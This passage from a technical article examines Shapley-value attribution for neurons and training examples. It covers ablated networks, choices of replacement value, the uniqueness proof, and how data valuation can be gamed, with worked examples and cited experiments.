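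Even when training starts from a pretrained model, a unit's contribution can depend partly on which other units are in the coalition. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned models on factual associations using different subsets of the training data, then tried to predict the results for subsets they had held back. Predictions that gave each group of examples a fixed contribution explained 58% of the variation, while predictions that let contributions depend on which other groups were present explained 67%. A group's average contribution over all coalitions can therefore differ from what it adds to the full training set.

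## Networks run with most of their units ablated

A model trained on only ten examples has weights fitted to those examples, but a network is not retrained after units are ablated. The ablated network usually fails long before only a handful of units remain, so many of the coalitions used to compute Shapley values for neurons are networks that no longer work.

### How many units a network can lose

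Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random order from their two image networks and repeated this 100 times. Inception-v3 broke down after losing about 10% of its filters, and SqueezeNet after losing about 20%. Roughly 90% of the coalition sizes for Inception-v3 and 80% for SqueezeNet are therefore too small for the network to work.

A network's accuracy can still change after it has stopped distinguishing between inputs. SqueezeNet sorted faces into two genders, and 60% of its test images belonged to one of them. Once the network gives the same answer for every face, its accuracy is either 60% or 40%, depending on the answer. Ghorbani and Zou saw it drop sharply from 60% to 40% as they removed more filters. A filter that happens to flip the answer gains or loses 20 points of credit in that order of arrival, although the network can't distinguish any two faces with or without it. Those 20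 points are about a third of the 58-point range between 40% and the intact network's 98%.

Language models may fail less abruptly when units are removed at random. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) zeroed up to 800 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. They tested three versions of StarCoder2, a code-writing model with 720 to 1,920 heads depending on the version. Performance declined gradually when the heads were chosen at random. This is a milder test than the one on Inception-v3, because everything outside the attention heads kept working. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's experiment, GPT-2 was already below chance with 30% of its neurons removed.

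Other experiments with random removal in language models removed too few units to show much about the rest of the curve. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024, lowered scores by about 6% on school mathematics problems and changed them by less than 3% on seven other tests. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity rose gradually when up to 1,000 random neurons were masked in models with about 70 billion parameters. Those models have more than a billion neurons, so masking 1,000 removes only about one in a million.

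### Filters whose loss breaks the network

Ghorbani and Zou's scores identified important filters even though many of the ablated networks no longer worked. Inception-v3 lost most of its accuracy without its 20 highest-scoring filters, and its accuracy fell to chance without the top 30.

Ghorbani and Zou also compared their scores with neuron conductance, a gradient-based measure computed without removing any units. Conductance measures how much of the change in the network's output passes through each unit as the input moves step by step from a blank baseline to the actual image.

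| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Top filters removed before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Carousel images recognised after removing the top 10 filters for that class | 20% | 64% |
| The same after removing the top 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Inception-v3's accuracy on normal images after removing the filters that an attack exploits | 67% (16 filters) | 53.2% (20 filters) |
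| SqueezeNet's accuracy on a demographically balanced set of faces after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |

The attack in the fourth row made tiny changes to images so that the network misclassified them. Removing the 16 filters chosen by Shapley value cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, though a new attack designed for the altered network would still work. In the last row, most of the improvement was on the faces of black women, for whom accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

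The comparison somewhat favours Neuron Shapley because its scores come from ablating filters, which is also how the test works. For overall accuracy, it also used 25,000 images, while conductance used 100. The carousel test is fairer in this respect because both methods used 25 images. The Shapley scores still did much better there, although each of the 25 test images accounts for four percentage points.

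A better control is the leave-one-out score, which uses the same kind of ablation. In tests on four image classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values harmed recognition more than removing those with the highest leave-one-out scores. Measuring a filter's effect when other filters are also missing must therefore provide useful information. But Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm stops removing filters once accuracy has collapsed, so almost all of that information came from networks that kept roughly 90% or more of their filters.

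These results show that the ranking finds filters whose loss breaks the network, but not how the intact network divides its work. Suppose a signal $s$ reaches two units, A and B, and the next layer adds their outputs. Unit A outputs $s$. Unit B outputs $\max(0, s-a)$, where $a$ is A's output, so B outputs zero whenever A works. If an experimenter sets A's output to zero, B outputs $s$ and the sum is unchanged. The network fails only without both units, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, even though A supplies the whole sum on every input in the intact network.

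### Inputs that never occurred in training

Each unit in a later layer sums weighted outputs from earlier units, and training sets its weights while all of those units are working. Ablation can produce sums far outside the range that occurs in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablation lowers performance. Deletion removes the information that the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, which may make the network treat the input like a different one, or may be inconsistent with the remaining units' values and produce activations that never occurred in training.

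Only the deletion effect measures how much the network depends on the unit, but spoofing can be the larger effect, as some of Qin and colleagues' results suggest. They zeroed four chosen neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18 to about 1.6 million. A model with no information about the text could achieve a perplexity of about 128,000, the size of the vocabulary, by giving every token the same probability. The damaged network does far worse because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens, which missing information alone doesn't force a model to do.

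The damage depends on what replaces the missing output. Suppose a later unit adds up the outputs of 1,000 earlier units, which vary independently from input to input, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total.

| Replacement | 10 units missing | 900 units missing |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 1,000 ± 32 | 1,000 ± 32 |
| Zero | 990 ± 31 | 100 ± 10 |
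| Each unit's mean | 1,000 ± 31 | 1,000 ± 10 |
| Each unit's value on some other input | 1,000 ± 32 | 1,000 ± 32 |

When ten units are ablated, the total stays close to normal whichever replacement is used. When 900 are ablated, replacing them with zeros puts the total 28 standard deviations below its usual level. Replacing them with their means preserves the level but removes most of the variation that distinguishes inputs. Replacing them with values from other inputs preserves both, but 90% of the variance is then unrelated to the input being processed.

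### What each replacement value asks

Zero ablation sets a unit's output to zero. This is a natural test for a neuron that is often off anyway, but less so for one whose output is never near zero. When many units are ablated, the shifts add up, as in the table. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zero ablation with mean ablation when cutting a language model down to the parts it needs for one task. With zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

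Ghorbani and Zou chose mean ablation, which replaces a unit's output with its mean, regardless of the input. Replacing one output among thousands does little harm, but replacing many can create a combination of outputs that never occurs in practice. If one filter outputs 1 for cats and another outputs 1 for dogs, and every image shows one or the other, their means might both be 0.5, a combination that no image produces.

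Fixing units at their mean outputs also makes layers inconsistent with each other. Suppose a filter receives −1 or 1 equally often and outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean output is 0.5. If ablation holds its input at the mean of 0, its output is always 0. But if a neighboring filter that normally behaves the same way is itself ablated, its output is held at 0.5, its mean in the intact network. The two outputs then differ, although neither carries any information about the image.

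Resampling gives a missing unit the value it had on another, randomly chosen input. This measures what happens when the unit carries realistic but irrelevant information. When many units are missing, their values can all come from the same other input, in which case they fit together but the network is in effect processing two inputs at once. Each value can also come from a different input, but then the combination is unrealistic even though each value is realistic on its own.

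Li and Janson propose a fourth option, a constant chosen to keep the ablated network's predictions as close as possible to the intact network's. They argue that ablation should measure how well the model could have performed without the unit's information, and that any further damage is spoofing. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average than the best constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to drawing constants at random, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and can't be lower than the loss of the best one.

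They tested this on GPT-2 with the task of completing a sentence with the right name, ablating one attention head or layer of neurons at a time. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant caused 33% as much loss as replacing it with the mean, 18% as much as resampling it and 11% as much as setting it to zero. By this measure, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the replacement value, even though only one component was ablated.

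The choice between zeros and means matters less when the missing units carry a lot of information. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for mathematics lowered scores on school problems by 41% with zeros and 36% with means, a difference within the margin of error. Most of that drop probably comes from deleting the heads' information, whereas a typical component of GPT-2 has little information to delete.

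Optimised constants can also help when most of a network is ablated. Li and Janson searched for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task when everything else is ablated. The best 1,000-connection circuit they found for the name task using optimised constants had 62% less loss than the best using means and 88% less than the best using resampled values.

The choice of replacement values for ablated units can also change which coalitions score well. Researchers had worked out by hand which parts of GPT-2 perform the name task. With optimised constants, the loss of this handmade circuit was about 1.4 times that of the best circuit of the same size. With the other replacements, it was more than six times that of smaller circuits found by search. Since $v(S)$ is measured in the same way, Shapley values computed with one replacement may be only weakly related to those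 computed with another.

But the best constants depend on which other units are missing, so a Shapley calculation would need new ones for every coalition. Li and Janson consider finding them intractable even for the candidate circuits in two of the search methods they compare. Choosing thousands of constants to make a heavily ablated network perform well is also a limited form of retraining, so the Shapley values would partly measure how well the network can be repaired.

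### When other units make up for a loss

Unit B above can compensate for A without retraining, because ablating A changes B's input. How well it compensates depends on the value that replaces A's output. Suppose $s$ is 0 or 2 equally often and the experimenter fixes A at its mean of 1. Then B outputs 0 or 1, and their sum is 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 2. Whether the network still works depends on how the next layer uses the sum.

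A simpler form of compensation is redundancy, where several units do the same job and any one of them is enough. Qin and colleagues found that removing any three of the four neurons whose joint loss ruined Llama-3.2-1B never raised its perplexity above 25. They report perplexity for all 16 combinations of the four, with every other neuron in place. These figures are enough to calculate Shapley values for a game with just these four players, using log-loss (the logarithm of perplexity) as the measure of damage.

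| Neuron | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.031 | 2.87 |
| Second | 0.021 | 2.85 |
| Third | 0.027 | 2.85 |
| Fourth | 0.011 | 2.82 |

Leave-one-out makes all four neurons look unimportant, but their Shapley values show that the network depends on them. At least 97% of each Shapley value comes from adding the neuron back when the other three are also missing. Before it is added back, the network is completely broken, even though it lacks only four of about 62 million neurons. The number of missing units is therefore a poor guide to whether a network still resembles the deployed one.

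A game over all 62 million neurons would mostly obscure this dependence. In a random order, only a fifth of the other neurons are present on average when the first of the four is added, and adding it to such a network may not help. Only one order in 10,000 has at least 90% of the other neurons present at that point.

Attention heads can also compensate for each other's removal. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one induction head barely affected how well the model recognized patterns, but removing three or more cut recall (the share of patterns found) by about 75%. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ablated a larger group of heads that included five known induction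 heads, which eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text.

Compensation can also make a network collapse suddenly, once the last substitute is gone. Katzy and colleagues saw a sudden collapse when they removed selected attention heads from StarCoder2 instead of random ones. They trained a separate classifier to predict from the attention patterns whether the model's answer would be right, and removed the heads with the most extreme influence on its predictions. Removing a few heads improved performance, but past a certain number every answer that had been right became wrong. In the smallest model, this took 100 to 400 of the 720 heads, depending on the task and on which end of the ranking they removed. The researchers suspect that several circuits can perform each task and that the collapse comes when the last one breaks, but say this needs more research.

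The number of units a network can lose also varies widely between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes two models that produce text about images. Masking chosen neurons step by step made both models write worse and then fail completely, one at step 5 and the other at step 1,200.

### Networks trained to lose units

If ablated networks fail because they were trained only with every unit present, training with some units missing should help. Dropout does this by switching off a random set of units at each training step. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet in which each filter had a 50% chance of being off. Its test accuracy was 95%, compared with 98% for the original.

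This network tolerated the removal of almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. Its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and removing high-scoring filters harmed it less, though removing the top 30 still made it useless.

Each training step switched off a different random half of the network's filters, so the chance that all 30 of these filters were off in a given step was about one in a billion. Training could therefore make the network robust to losing any few of them without making it robust to losing them all. Shapley values average over coalitions drawn by choosing a size uniformly and then a random coalition of that size, and all 30 filters are missing from about 3% of these.

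Dropout also covers only a narrow range of coalition sizes. With 2,976 filters and a 50% chance of dropping each, nearly every training step leaves between 1,400 and 1,570 of them active, which is about 6% of the sizes in the Shapley average. Making every coalition realistic would require training the network at all sizes, including those where no amount of training could make it work well.

Other training choices affect redundancy too. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, a 2004 method that estimates Shapley values by disabling many combinations of units. The paper extends the method to outputs with many parts, so a unit can have a separate score for every pixel of an image. One experiment used small networks with 200 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits, and set the output of each disabled neuron to zero.

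Some of these networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make a network rely on a few neurons. Removing their 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced them to guessing, while a network trained without the penalty still got about half of the digits right after the same removal. Removing the other 160 made no difference to the penalised networks. A network can therefore run well with 80% of its neurons ablated if the remaining 20% are the highest-scoring ones, but a random coalition of 40 neurons would include only about eight of the top 40.

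### Experts and image generators

The same paper scores the 256 experts of Mixtral, which has eight in each of its 32 layers. Estimating the scores from 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one GPU. In one early layer, removing a single expert lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven made little difference.

Random coalitions of Mixtral's experts are unrealistic even though the model normally uses only two experts per layer for each token. Its router picks the two that suit the token, and a random coalition is drawn without regard to that choice. With half of the experts removed, both of the router's usual picks are missing in about a quarter of the layers. With only 26 experts left, about a tenth of the total, about 13 of the 32 layers have none. Every random order includes coalitions of both sizes, because it adds experts one at a time until all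 are present.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* acknowledges that the scores describe what a unit contributes, not how it contributes. It adds that individual scores can't show when two neurons do overlapping work, and that detecting this would require scores for pairs.

Its last experiment shows that a unit's contribution depends on which other units are missing. The network generated pictures of faces, and its 1,987 filters fell into groups with similar effects on the image. Disabling a group responsible for brown hair made the person blond, and disabling one responsible for teeth turned an open smile into a closed one. Disabling the groups for eyes and teeth together closed the smile but left a dark patch around the eyes. In the intact network, then, the brown-hair filters contribute the difference between brown hair and blond. But their Shapley values also average in their contributions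 to networks that lack the filters for blond hair, or for most of the face.

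## What the Shapley axioms do and do not settle

The axioms imply that the score of a brown-hair filter depends partly on networks that lack most of the face filters. Anyone who accepts efficiency, symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity for every game must average the filter's contribution over those networks too, using the weights in Shapley's formula. The proof shows where each coalition's utility enters the score, and how little we can infer from the axioms about the deployed model.

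### The uniqueness proof

Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, gives the proof in full. It builds every game out of very simple ones, usually called unanimity games. For a nonempty coalition $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ gives a coalition the value 1 if it contains every member of $T$, and 0 otherwise. With $v(\emptyset)=0$, the argument runs as follows:

1. A unit outside $T$ never affects whether a coalition contains all of $T$, so the null-player condition gives it a score of 0 in $u_T$.
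2. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores.
3. The full set has the value 1, so by efficiency each member of $T$ scores $1/|T|$.
4. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, $v=\sum_T c_T\,u_T$, and only one choice of weights works: $$c_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S)$$
5. By linearity, $\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i} c_T/|T|$.

For step 4, a game assigns a number to each of the $2^n-1$ nonempty coalitions, and there are equally many unanimity games, so it is enough to show that no unanimity game is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose some weighted sum of unanimity games, with weights that are not all zero, is zero for every coalition. Let $T$ be a smallest coalition whose game $u_T$ has a nonzero weight $c_T$. On $T$, $u_T$ is the only game with both a nonzero weight and a nonzero value, so the sum equals $c_T$. But the sum is zero, so $c_T$ is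 zero, which contradicts the choice of $T$.

In the three-unit game, $v=u_{AC}+u_{BC}-u_{ABC}$. The pairs {A, C} and {B, C} are each worth 1, and subtracting $u_{ABC}$ makes the full set worth 1 instead of 2. A scores $1/2-1/3=1/6$ and C scores $1/2+1/2-1/3=2/3$, as in the table of six orders.

Step 4 introduces the unrealistic coalitions. The weight for a pair of photographs depends on the accuracy of a classifier trained on each photograph alone. The weight $c_N$ is the sum of the utilities of every coalition, each multiplied by +1 or −1, which means 1,023 utilities with ten units. Every unit's score includes $c_N$, so if a researcher leaves $v$ undefined for a single coalition because no sensible model corresponds to it, no unit has a Shapley value.

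### Which games the axioms have to cover

The proof applies linearity to unanimity games, which no learning algorithm is likely to produce. Requiring the axioms only in realistic games might avoid the strange coalitions. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that applying the axioms only to the subgames of a game $v$, and to their sums and differences, is enough to fix the scores in $v$. In the subgame on a coalition $T$, only the members of $T$ have any effect.

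This removes the artificial games but keeps the small coalitions. The piece $c_{AC}\,u_{AC}$, for example, is the subgame on {A, C} minus the subgames on {A} and {C}. Larger pieces come from subgames in the same way. The subgame on two photographs describes what one can learn from those two photographs alone.

Whether the axioms determine a unique value can depend on which games they are applied to. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* says that Shapley's original theorem covered superadditive games, in which two groups with no members in common produce at least as much together as they do separately. Training data usually break this rule. If each of two small datasets raises accuracy by 50 points, both together can't raise it by 100. Later proofs cover all games, so this is not an objection to the formula.

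Other restrictions do make a difference, such as allowing only games in which every utility is 0 or 1 and adding a unit never lowers the utility. The three-unit game is one of these. If the full set has a value of 1 in two such games, it has a value of 2 in their sum, which therefore falls outside the class, so linearity almost never applies. A rule that gives null players zero and splits the total equally among the other units then satisfies all four axioms, and it gives A, B and C a third each.

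Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use much the same equal-split rule to show how much depends on linearity, the only axiom the rule fails among all games. They cite a game theory textbook that calls the additive form of linearity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. The sum does have a meaning for test accuracy, which is an average over test examples. But without linearity, efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition still allow the equal split, whose scores give almost no information about the units.

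### Two games that agree near the full model

Of the four axioms, only efficiency refers to the utility of the full set, and it fixes only the sum of the scores. Two games with ten units show how much the individual scores can still vary. In the first, every unit adds 0.09 to the utility of any coalition it joins. The second differs only in that coalitions of five or fewer units have 0.2 more utility if they include unit 1.

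| | Unit 1 | Each other unit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score, both games | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shapley value, first game | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shapley value, second game | 0.19 | 0.079 |

Unit 1 gains 0.2 when it joins a coalition of zero to four others. These are five of the ten possible coalition sizes, so its score rises by $\frac{5}{10}\times 0.2=0.1$. By efficiency, the other nine units lose 0.1 in total, and by symmetry each loses about 0.011. Direct calculation gives the same loss. When another unit joins a coalition of five that includes unit 1, the coalition grows to six and the 0.2 bonus disappears. Of the coalitions of five that this other unit can join, 5/9 include unit 1, so its score changes by $-\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{5}{9}\times 0.2\approx-0.011$.

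All the axioms hold in both games. With six or more units present, the units are exactly equal in both games, but in the second game unit 1 looks more than twice as valuable as any other. The changes would be the same for any first game, not just one with starting values of 0.09.

If utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, knowing the utilities of all coalitions of six or more units hardly narrows down a single unit's score. Changing the utilities of smaller coalitions can still move that score across a range as wide as the whole utility scale.

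With a thousand training examples, changes confined to the smallest coalitions have less effect on a score, but the scores themselves are also smaller. Suppose one example raises accuracy by 20 points in every coalition of up to ten examples that includes it, and makes no difference to larger ones. This adds 0.002 to its score. If all the scores sum to 85 points of accuracy, or 0.85, the average is 0.00085, so the example gets more than twice the average score for an effect that is absent from the deployed model.

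### Testing the null-player condition and symmetry

In the three-unit game, neuron A carries a signal, B is its backup and outputs zero whenever A works, and C is a later neuron that needs the signal from either A or B. B is not a null player, because adding it to {C} changes the value, and its Shapley value is 1/6.

B outputs zero on every input to the intact network, so its Shapley value of 1/6 is wrong as a description of what the intact network does. The value is reasonable as credit for a spare part, because the network would fail without B if A broke.

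Adding A or B to a coalition that contains neither gives the same utility, 0 without C and 1 with C. Symmetry therefore requires that they get equal credit, even though only A carries the signal while the network is intact. If an engineer swapped their roles, making A the backup, every coalition would keep the same utility. No score calculated from $v$ can therefore reveal which unit is the backup, whether it uses Shapley's weights or any others. Leave-one-out, for example, gives both units zero. The researcher loses that information by reducing the network to a list of utilities, before any averaging.

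Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem with input features. The axioms hold for the constructed game $v$, but users want them to hold for the model. In one of their examples, a model takes features $x$ and $y$ and outputs $y^2$. The data contain a rare case with $x=5$ and $y=5$ and two common cases with $x=1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2. To explain the rare case, a popular method defines the utility of a set of features as the model's average output over all cases that match on those features. With no features known, the average is about 2.5. Knowing either $x=5$ or $y=5$ leaves only the rare case, which raises the average to 25. Each feature therefore receives half of the 22.5-point increase, even though the model never uses $x$.

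The effect also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of its ten features. The method still gave nonzero scores to the other seven, so an auditor could conclude that a model depends on a feature it does not use.

In "The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation", Sundararajan and Najmi say that there are so many ways to define the game that the uniqueness theorem is "meaningless" as an argument for any one of them. They instead state axioms about the model itself and remove a feature by replacing it with its value in a chosen baseline input. They prove that the resulting method is the only one that satisfies their longer list of axioms. But they note that it tends to create unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels turned black, so a uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee realistic coalitions.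 A similar theorem for neurons would need axioms about the network's computation, including what replaces an ablated neuron's output.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third input independently of the others produces combinations that never occur in the data, yet the model's outputs for them still affect the scores. They also describe an attack in which other researchers built a model that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial inputs used to calculate the scores. The researchers designed that difference to hide the discrimination, whereas the difference between near-full and small coalitions in the ten-unit example was arbitrary.

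*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some sets of features should not count towards a feature's importance, although game theory accepts all coalitions. It gives this as one reason Shapley values can mislead about features. The argument applies fairly well to neurons, since ablation also produces inputs that the rest of the network never received in training. It is weaker for training examples, because a classifier trained on six of them still works as designed, even if it performs poorly.

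### Testing efficiency and linearity

Efficiency makes the scores of all units add up to the full utility, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the sum for a smaller group. In the three-unit game, the scores of A and B add up to 1/3, yet removing both lowers the utility from 1 to 0. The axioms therefore don't justify adding up the scores of a group of neurons to predict the damage from deleting it.

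The scores also depend on how the researcher divides the system into units. With one cat photograph and one dog photograph, each scores 1/2. Adding a copy of the cat photograph gives the three-unit game, where the two cat photographs together score 1/3 and the dog photograph scores 2/3. With 999 cat photographs, their combined score is 1/1000. Each split follows from the axioms, which apply to whatever list of units the researcher chooses. Kumar and colleagues make this point about features, where it means that two audits of effectively the same model can produce different results if only one counts a redundant feature separately.

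Linearity relates the Shapley values of different utilities when one utility is a weighted sum of the others. It does not cover nonlinear changes to the performance measure, even those that keep all models in the same order. For example, mean squared error (MSE) and its square root (RMSE) always rank two regression models in the same order. Suppose three training examples A, B and C give the following errors.

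| Trained on | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 9 |
| B | 100 | 10 |
| A and C | 16 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |

With three units, the difference between A's and B's Shapley values is the average of their difference in utility alone and their difference when each is paired with C. Under MSE, A is 19 better alone and 12 worse with C, so A's Shapley value is 3.5 higher. Under RMSE, A is 1 better alone and 2 worse with C, so B's is 0.5 higher. MSE gives more weight than RMSE to differences between models that perform badly, which here are the ones from the smaller coalitions. Leave-one-out uses only the last two rows and ranks B first under both metrics.

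### Different utilities with the same scores

The ten-unit example shows that one deployed model is compatible with very different scores. Conversely, *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, one cannot tell from the scores which of two training sets gives the better model.

Their simplest example has three data owners and three equally common types of test case. In the first scenario, each owner has training data for a different type. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have data for the first two types, and owner 3 has data for the third.

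| Coalition | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {2} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2} | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {1, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

All three owners score 1/3 in both scenarios. In the second scenario, a buyer who can afford two datasets should avoid the pair {1, 2}, but can't tell this from the scores.

A game with ten units has 1,023 free utility values but only ten Shapley values, so the utility values can vary in 1,013 independent directions without changing any score. Wang and colleagues show that for any list of scores and any pair of datasets, there are two utility functions that produce those scores but rank the two datasets in opposite order.

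Suppose a procedure uses only the scores and picks the first dataset with probability $p$. It is right with probability $p$ under one of these utilities and $1-p$ under the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so no such procedure can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. The theorem also covers leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values, so changing the weights on coalition sizes doesn't remove this limit.

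This is a worst case over all possible utilities, and Wang and colleagues identify conditions under which selecting examples by Shapley value works. If a dataset contains $k$ clean examples and some bad ones, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility of any coalition, then the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values are the best set of that size. Selecting by Shapley value also works at every size if the utility depends only on a sum of fixed weights, one per example, and never falls as that sum rises.

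Their experiments with logistic regression fit this account. On clean data, selecting the examples with the highest scores worked about as well as selecting at random, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. After the researchers flipped many of the labels, selection by score matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets at each size. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the poor results on clean data, because each set of scores used up to 40,000 evaluations of the utility.

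### Scoring each test example separately

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* replies that utilities in machine learning are not arbitrary, because they come from actual datasets and learning algorithms. It attributes the poor results to compressing several kinds of usefulness into one number. Two training examples may have the same score although one helps a model recognize cats and the other helps it recognize dogs, and someone who already has plenty of cat examples needs the dog example more.

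Its method, NASH, calculates a separate list of Shapley values for each validation example, with a utility of 1 if the model classifies that example correctly and 0 if it doesn't. This requires no additional training, because measuring accuracy already involves checking every validation example. The main assumption is that a training example never helps with a given validation example in some coalitions and harms it in others, though it may make no difference in some. Under this assumption, if a training set's Shapley values for a validation example add up to more than some threshold, a model trained on that set probably classifies the example correctly.

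Simply adding up these sums over the validation examples would, by linearity, give the ordinary Shapley values again. NASH instead applies a curve with diminishing returns to each sum before adding. If $\hat u_j(M)$ is the total score of the selected set $M$ for validation example $j$, the method looks for the set that maximises

$$-\sum_j e^{-\lambda \hat u_j(M)}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the returns diminish. It adds one training example at a time, always the one that raises this total most.

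NASH solves the problem with the three data owners. For the first type of test case, the owners' scores are 1, 0 and 0 in the first scenario and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the second, so the separate scores distinguish the scenarios. With $x=e^{-\lambda/2}$, the objective in the second scenario is $-(2x^2+1)$ for the pair {1, 2} and $-(2x+x^2)$ for {1, 3}. The value for {1, 3} is larger by $(1-x)^2$, so NASH ranks {1, 3} higher for every positive $\lambda$. In the first scenario it ranks the two pairs equally, which is correct.

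In the paper's main tests, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. These tests covered logistic regression on three datasets and fine-tuning of two older language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, on three language tasks. NASH also beat ordinary Data Shapley when some labels were wrong. It requires little extra computation. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples took less than a minute once their Shapley values for 5,000 validation examples were known.

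The method makes better use of the scores but still relies on small coalitions to calculate them. Its consistency assumption, like the null-player condition, applies to every coalition. The paper reports few violations in its tests. However, the barred 7 misleads a classifier trained on ten examples and helps one trained on ten thousand, which would violate the assumption if both effects occurred on the same validation image. The ten-unit example also applies separately to each validation example's scores.

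### Choices that no axiom settles

The Shapley axioms take $v$ as given, so whoever computes the scores must first decide what small coalitions are worth. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that many such choices are equally defensible and that a dishonest valuator can exploit this freedom. Semivalues, which drop the efficiency axiom, have the same problem.

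One example is an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the data do not determine a unique model. The analyst might add regularisation for these coalitions, as would be sensible with only 80 records, or treat them as worth no more than having no data. Neither choice changes the model trained on all 1,000 records. One software package for data valuation ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset or algorithm.

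Diehl and Wilson measured the effect of three such choices on five datasets, three for classification and two for regression:

- the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, from zero up to 10% of the dataset;
- MSE or RMSE as the measure of a regression model's performance;
- the cost of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive, with 100 settings in a narrow range.

With Shapley values scaled to an average payout of 1, changing only the size threshold could raise the median person's payout in a credit dataset by about 5, and some people's by up to 15. Across all datasets and choices, between 2% and 5% of examples could move into or out of the lowest-scoring 10%, the group that a filter at that level removes.

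The learning curve from the earlier hypothetical example helps explain why the threshold matters so much. Accuracy there is 10% with no data, 85% with a tenth of the training set and 95% with all of it. If coalitions below a tenth count as untrained, with 10% accuracy, the 75 points between 10% and 85% all come from the single step that reaches the threshold. Examples still receive this credit, which is 88% of the total, but in almost equal shares, because an example's share depends on the average accuracy of the threshold-sized coalitions that include it, and with a thousand examples each of those coalitions has a hundred members. Without the threshold, the same 75 points go to examples according to what each adds to smaller coalitions.

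A dishonest valuator can find the most favourable threshold with little computation. The Shapley value is a sum of one average per coalition size, so the valuator can estimate these averages once and recombine them for each threshold. The chosen threshold may well be a reasonable treatment of small datasets, and the valuator can defend it as one.

These ranges compare the best and worst choice for each person, so they show how far a payout can move, not how much two careful analysts would typically disagree. A 10% threshold is also generous in a large dataset, where a tenth of the examples may be plenty to train on. Still, the experiments change one choice at a time, and a real valuation involves several at once.

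Leave-one-out scores don't depend on how one treats small coalitions, and their ranking stays the same under any change of measure that preserves the order of models. Banzhaf rankings were steady when the threshold changed, because the Banzhaf value gives small coalitions little weight, but they changed about as much as Shapley rankings when the performance measure or the cost ratio changed. The axioms can't determine which performance measure or cost ratio to use for any of these scores.

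### The case for coalitions far from the full model

Leave-one-out scores avoid these problems because they compare the full model only with versions missing one unit, but this also means they can't detect redundant units. In the three-unit game, A and B both score zero. The four Llama neurons whose joint removal ruined the model also each scored within a few hundredths of zero.

Narahari gives a much larger version of the glove game, in which 1,000,000 people each own a left glove and 1,000,001 each own a right glove. Leave-one-out gives every right glove a score of 0, since there is a spare, and every left glove a score of 1. The Shapley values are 0.499557 for a right glove and 0.500443 for a left one. The Shapley result is surely the better summary, because one surplus glove in two million shouldn't make all the right gloves worthless.

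But correcting leave-one-out here doesn't require very small coalitions. If we remove a hundred random gloves from the two million, 99.995% remain, and the removed gloves are about as likely to include more right gloves as more left ones. Adding a right glove then completes a pair about 46% of the time.

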